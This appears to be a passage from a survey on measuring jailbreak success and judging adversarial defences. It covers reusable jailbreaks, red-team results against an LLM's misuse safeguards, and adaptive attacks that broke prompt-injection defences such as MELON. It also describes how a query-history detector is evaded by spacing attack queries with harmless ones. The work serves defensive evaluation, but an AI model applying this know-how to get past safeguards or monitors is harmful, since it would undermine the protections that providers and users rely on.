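A second check can remove many false successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests and had three models re-examine every apparent success. If such a check catches nine out of ten false positives, a false positive rate of 1% falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. But it can't recover successes that the first judge missed.

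Tan and colleagues limit the problem in another way. One model guides the attack and selects a single prompt for each request, and the HarmBench classifier then judges the result. Extra attempts therefore don't give the final judge extra chances to err. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction, so the result doesn't depend on how a model rates the text.

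Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of success rates fail because the rates measure different things or measure the same thing badly. A perfect judge would fix only the second problem, because the success rate of a single reply and the share of requests broken within 100 replies are different quantities.

### One success or a reusable jailbreak

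ASR@B counts a request as broken if any prompt works on it once, but that prompt may not work again. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who gets lucky within 100 attempts will still need another 100 on average to succeed again. Testers have to resend the same prompt many times to find out whether a jailbreak is reliable, and try it on other requests to find out whether it is universal.

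A reusable jailbreak can justify a very long search. The one in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, described earlier, took about 660,000 queries to develop. If such a jailbreak then worked on 10,000 requests, the search would add an average of only 66 queries per request. The attacker could also share it, and a limit on queries per account would do little to stop thousands of people from using it once each.

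Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity partly by how many different harmful tasks it works on. The other criteria are how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The company reports no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in its most severe category.

Part of that evidence comes from two outside teams that tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak. It did get working exploits in four sessions, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Together, the two teams sent about 2% as many prompts as the Boundary Point attack, so their results are weak evidence about an attacker who can send that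 many.

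## The dispute over judging defences by attack cost

Researchers disagree about which attackers a defence has to withstand. Some hold that a defence is sound only if it works against an attacker who knows everything about it. Others think few attackers know that much, and that a defence is adequate if it makes attacks too expensive for the people likely to try them.

### The two arguments

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue for testing with a well-informed attacker. The full case has three premises:

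- Defences that did well in weak tests have usually failed once attackers took account of how they work.
- Attackers can find out how a defence works, so its strength should not depend on a secret design.
- Weights can leak, and a company can't easily replace them.

The case for judging defences by cost comes from Eykholt and colleagues, from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and from Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. It also has three premises:

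- Real attackers rarely use the methods in research papers, because simpler tricks work.
- They face fees, bans and limited access, which white-box tests ignore.
- Robust training makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so protection against an unlikely attacker can do more harm than good.

### Defences that only hid gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine only masked the gradient and left the adversarial examples in place. Some of these seven included a step with no useful derivative, some made random changes, and some ran a chain of computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

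One defence resized and padded every image at random. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many randomly resized and padded versions of the image, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They knew how the defence chose its random numbers but not which ones it would choose.

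This record is a good reason not to trust a single attack. It is weaker evidence about attack cost, because the designers had all claimed that their defences would withstand white-box attackers. The fact that those claims were false doesn't show that a defence meant only for query-limited attackers would fail.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the designers had reported rates near zero. Many of the attacks used no gradients. A language model proposed prompts and improved them using feedback, and more than 500 people competed to break some of the defences. Two defences that add or mark text in the prompt let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks that adapted. However, the researchers were testing whether each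 defence could be broken, not how much effort it took, so they gave the attackers ample computing power. A provider can't tell from their results how many of these attacks a query limit would stop.

### Secret designs and replaceable secrets

Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers in 1883, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. He allowed one secret, the key, because users can change it after a leak. His principle therefore doesn't require every defence to survive a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues also accept that a defender may hide weights and random numbers, but say the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries.

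Keeping a defence's design secret can help a little. A defence called MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, MELON treats them as a response to instructions in something the agent read. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 76% of the time without using knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with it, so secrecy would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that succeed with full knowledge.

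Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the effect of hiding only whether an image classifier has any defence against adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 models. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended models, the worst defended surrogate beat the undefended ones by only about 5 points. Secrecy therefore mainly protects an undefended model that attackers believe to be defended. An attacker who can make two attempts could try one surrogate of each kind.

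A model's weights are harder to replace than a cryptographic key. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's weights and used the same ones in Gmail, so a white-box attack was realistic without any leak. Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time, and the file still worked.

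Google could not take back the published weights, but it could easily train a new network from a different random seed. Keeping that seed secret protects little. Attacks prepared on one surrogate trained from another seed still succeeded 35% of the time with ten bytes changed, and attacks prepared on more surrogates worked almost as well as a direct attack.

Google instead adopted a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. An attacker who used 512 surrogates trained with other keys and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only about 20% of the time. A short key is easier to guard than a published model, but changing the key requires training a new network, since the network learns from scrambled bytes. The Gmail study acknowledges that white-box attackers and attackers with very large query budgets could still succeed. Its aim was to ensure that Magika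 was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences. Nasr and Carlini worked on both this study and the one that broke 12 defences, so the same researchers can apply either standard, depending on the defence's purpose.

Weights can also leak. Eykholt and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI left source code and credentials on a misconfigured server, where an attacker could have used them to download details of its models. If a company's weights have a 5% chance of leaking each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%. A white-box test measures how much protection would remain after a leak. Eykholt and colleagues reply that a leak is a failure of ordinary security, which the company should prevent with ordinary security measures.

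### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages from a security company whose detector had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike the detector's training data. In others, attackers had used old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

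This is weak evidence that gradient attacks are rare, because the sample included only pages that made the detector uncertain. A successful adversarial example could have made the detector confidently wrong, which would have kept it out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, assigned a cost to each change a phisher could make to a website, based on how long it takes. A change that takes up to a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four. The median cost of evasion was two units for all four types of classifier they tested, and most of the changes affected the same three low-cost features. They conclude that no classifier can raise this cost unless the features or the costs of changing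 them are different. But their proof assumes that the classifier already accepts many phishing sites after one low-cost change, so it doesn't rule out a better classifier.

Query counts also leave out the attacker's own work. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defences. Only three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

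Attackers have more access to some systems than to others. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, the first of which block bulk activity such as repeated queries. Its decisions are also delayed, so a spammer gets little feedback. A commercial image service answers every query immediately. Fenaux and colleagues say that rate limits can largely counter query attacks, but that doesn't hold for DPAttack, which needs only about 20 queries on commercial image services.

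Knowing the defence can also help an attacker avoid detection. Eykholt and colleagues protected an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a version of Blacklight that remembered the last 50 queries. The Square attack fooled the network without detection in only 13 of 100 trials. Attackers who inserted more than 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds almost always succeeded. They had to make extra queries and guess how many the detector remembered, but the defence was much weaker once they guessed correctly.

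### When robust training is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris calculate how much ordinary accuracy a company should give up for robustness. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worthwhile if the loss of accuracy, z, is less than

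p·A.

With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model needs at least 94.05% accuracy, even before the cost of training it.

Real defences stop only some attacks, and a successful attack may cost more than an ordinary error. If a defence raises accuracy under attack by g, it breaks even when a successful attack costs

(1 − p)·z / (p·g)

times as much as an ordinary error. In the ImageNet tests of PubDef described earlier, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 17.4 points and raised accuracy under the best transfer attack by 36.2 points. With 1% attacks, it breaks even at a cost ratio of about 48. PubDef lost 1.8 points and gained 63, so it breaks even at a ratio of about 3. A defence against less-informed attackers can therefore be worth using where general robust training is not, even though a white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero.

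These calculations treat p as fixed, but attackers will send more attacks if the attacks work. Raff and colleagues recommend checking random samples of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. They consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies, but advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to consider robust training. They also consider robust training useful after a data theft, or where customers receive a copy of the model that they could reverse-engineer.

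### Reusing an attack

Reusing an adversarial image lowers the average number of queries per use, as it does for a jailbreak. If an attacker makes 10,000 queries to find an altered image that then gets past a filter 1,000 times, the average is 10 queries per use.

Suppose that a service charges $1.50 per 1,000 queries, flags half of the search queries, and closes an account after seven flags, and that a new account costs $5. A search of 10,000 queries then costs $15 in fees and about $3,575 for 715 accounts.

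| Uses before the image stops working | Search queries per use | Fees per use | Fees and accounts per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $15.00 | $3,590 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $1.50 | $359 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $0.015 | $3.59 |

If the service blocks the image after 10 uses instead of 1,000, the attacker needs a hundred times as many queries per use, even though the search takes the same number in total. This works only if the attacker can't easily make a new version that also gets through. Raff and colleagues propose retraining a model every quarter to shorten an attack's useful life, but the Gmail results suggest that many attacks would survive retraining.

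### Systems that can tolerate failures

A spam filter can be useful without stopping every message. If spammers make 5,000 attempts and a better filter lowers the success rate of each attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of spam messages that get through falls from 50 to 5. A spammer who earns little per message may then give up.

The same improvement barely helps a company if a single malicious attachment can let an attacker into its network. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success falls only from nearly 100% to 99.3%. To keep it below 1%, the defence would have to stop all but about one attempt in 500,000. The attacker may also be willing to spend as much as one success is worth, which could be enough to steal the model's weights. A company in this position needs to know its model's white-box robustness and have other barriers in case the model fails.

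### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation gives results for several kinds of attacker, because a defence can do well against one and fail against another.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| White-box result | Accuracy when the attacker has the weights and knows the defence |
| Adaptive black-box result | Accuracy under query attacks designed for this defence |
| Zero-query transfer | Accuracy under the best attack from several surrogates, both defended and undefended |
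| Budget | Queries per input and in preparation, flagged queries, computing time, money and human work |
| Access level | Scores or labels, and every secret the attacker lacks |
| False positives | Share of honest inputs that the defence rejects or mislabels |

Every result also needs a perturbation limit or, where none applies, another definition of success. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a restricted attacker for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of where such an attacker might exist.

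Athalye and colleagues recommend using the most successful attack for each image. If one attack breaks half of the images and a second breaks the other half, every image is vulnerable even though each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy.

A result labelled "white-box" may still come from a weak attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives attackers full access to a network intrusion detector, and argues that a model that is robust under these conditions would be even more robust in practice. But it tests only three gradient attacks, which could all fail if the gradients were hidden. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) also tests transfer and query attacks, partly to check whether robustness against gradient attacks extends to attackers who don't use gradients.

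Comparing attacks with unequal query budgets can also mislead. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports a 31.5% success rate for an adaptive white-box attack that used 38 queries on average, and 24.3% for the Square attack, which used 2,847. It treats the similar rates as evidence of genuine robustness. But it capped the white-box attack at 50 queries, while Athalye and colleagues ran theirs for 100 to 10,000 steps. A longer white-box attack might have succeeded far more often.

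Evaluators can look for signs of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a multi-step one, random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or an attack with no perturbation limit sometimes failing. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass such checks and still owe its apparent robustness to hidden gradients.
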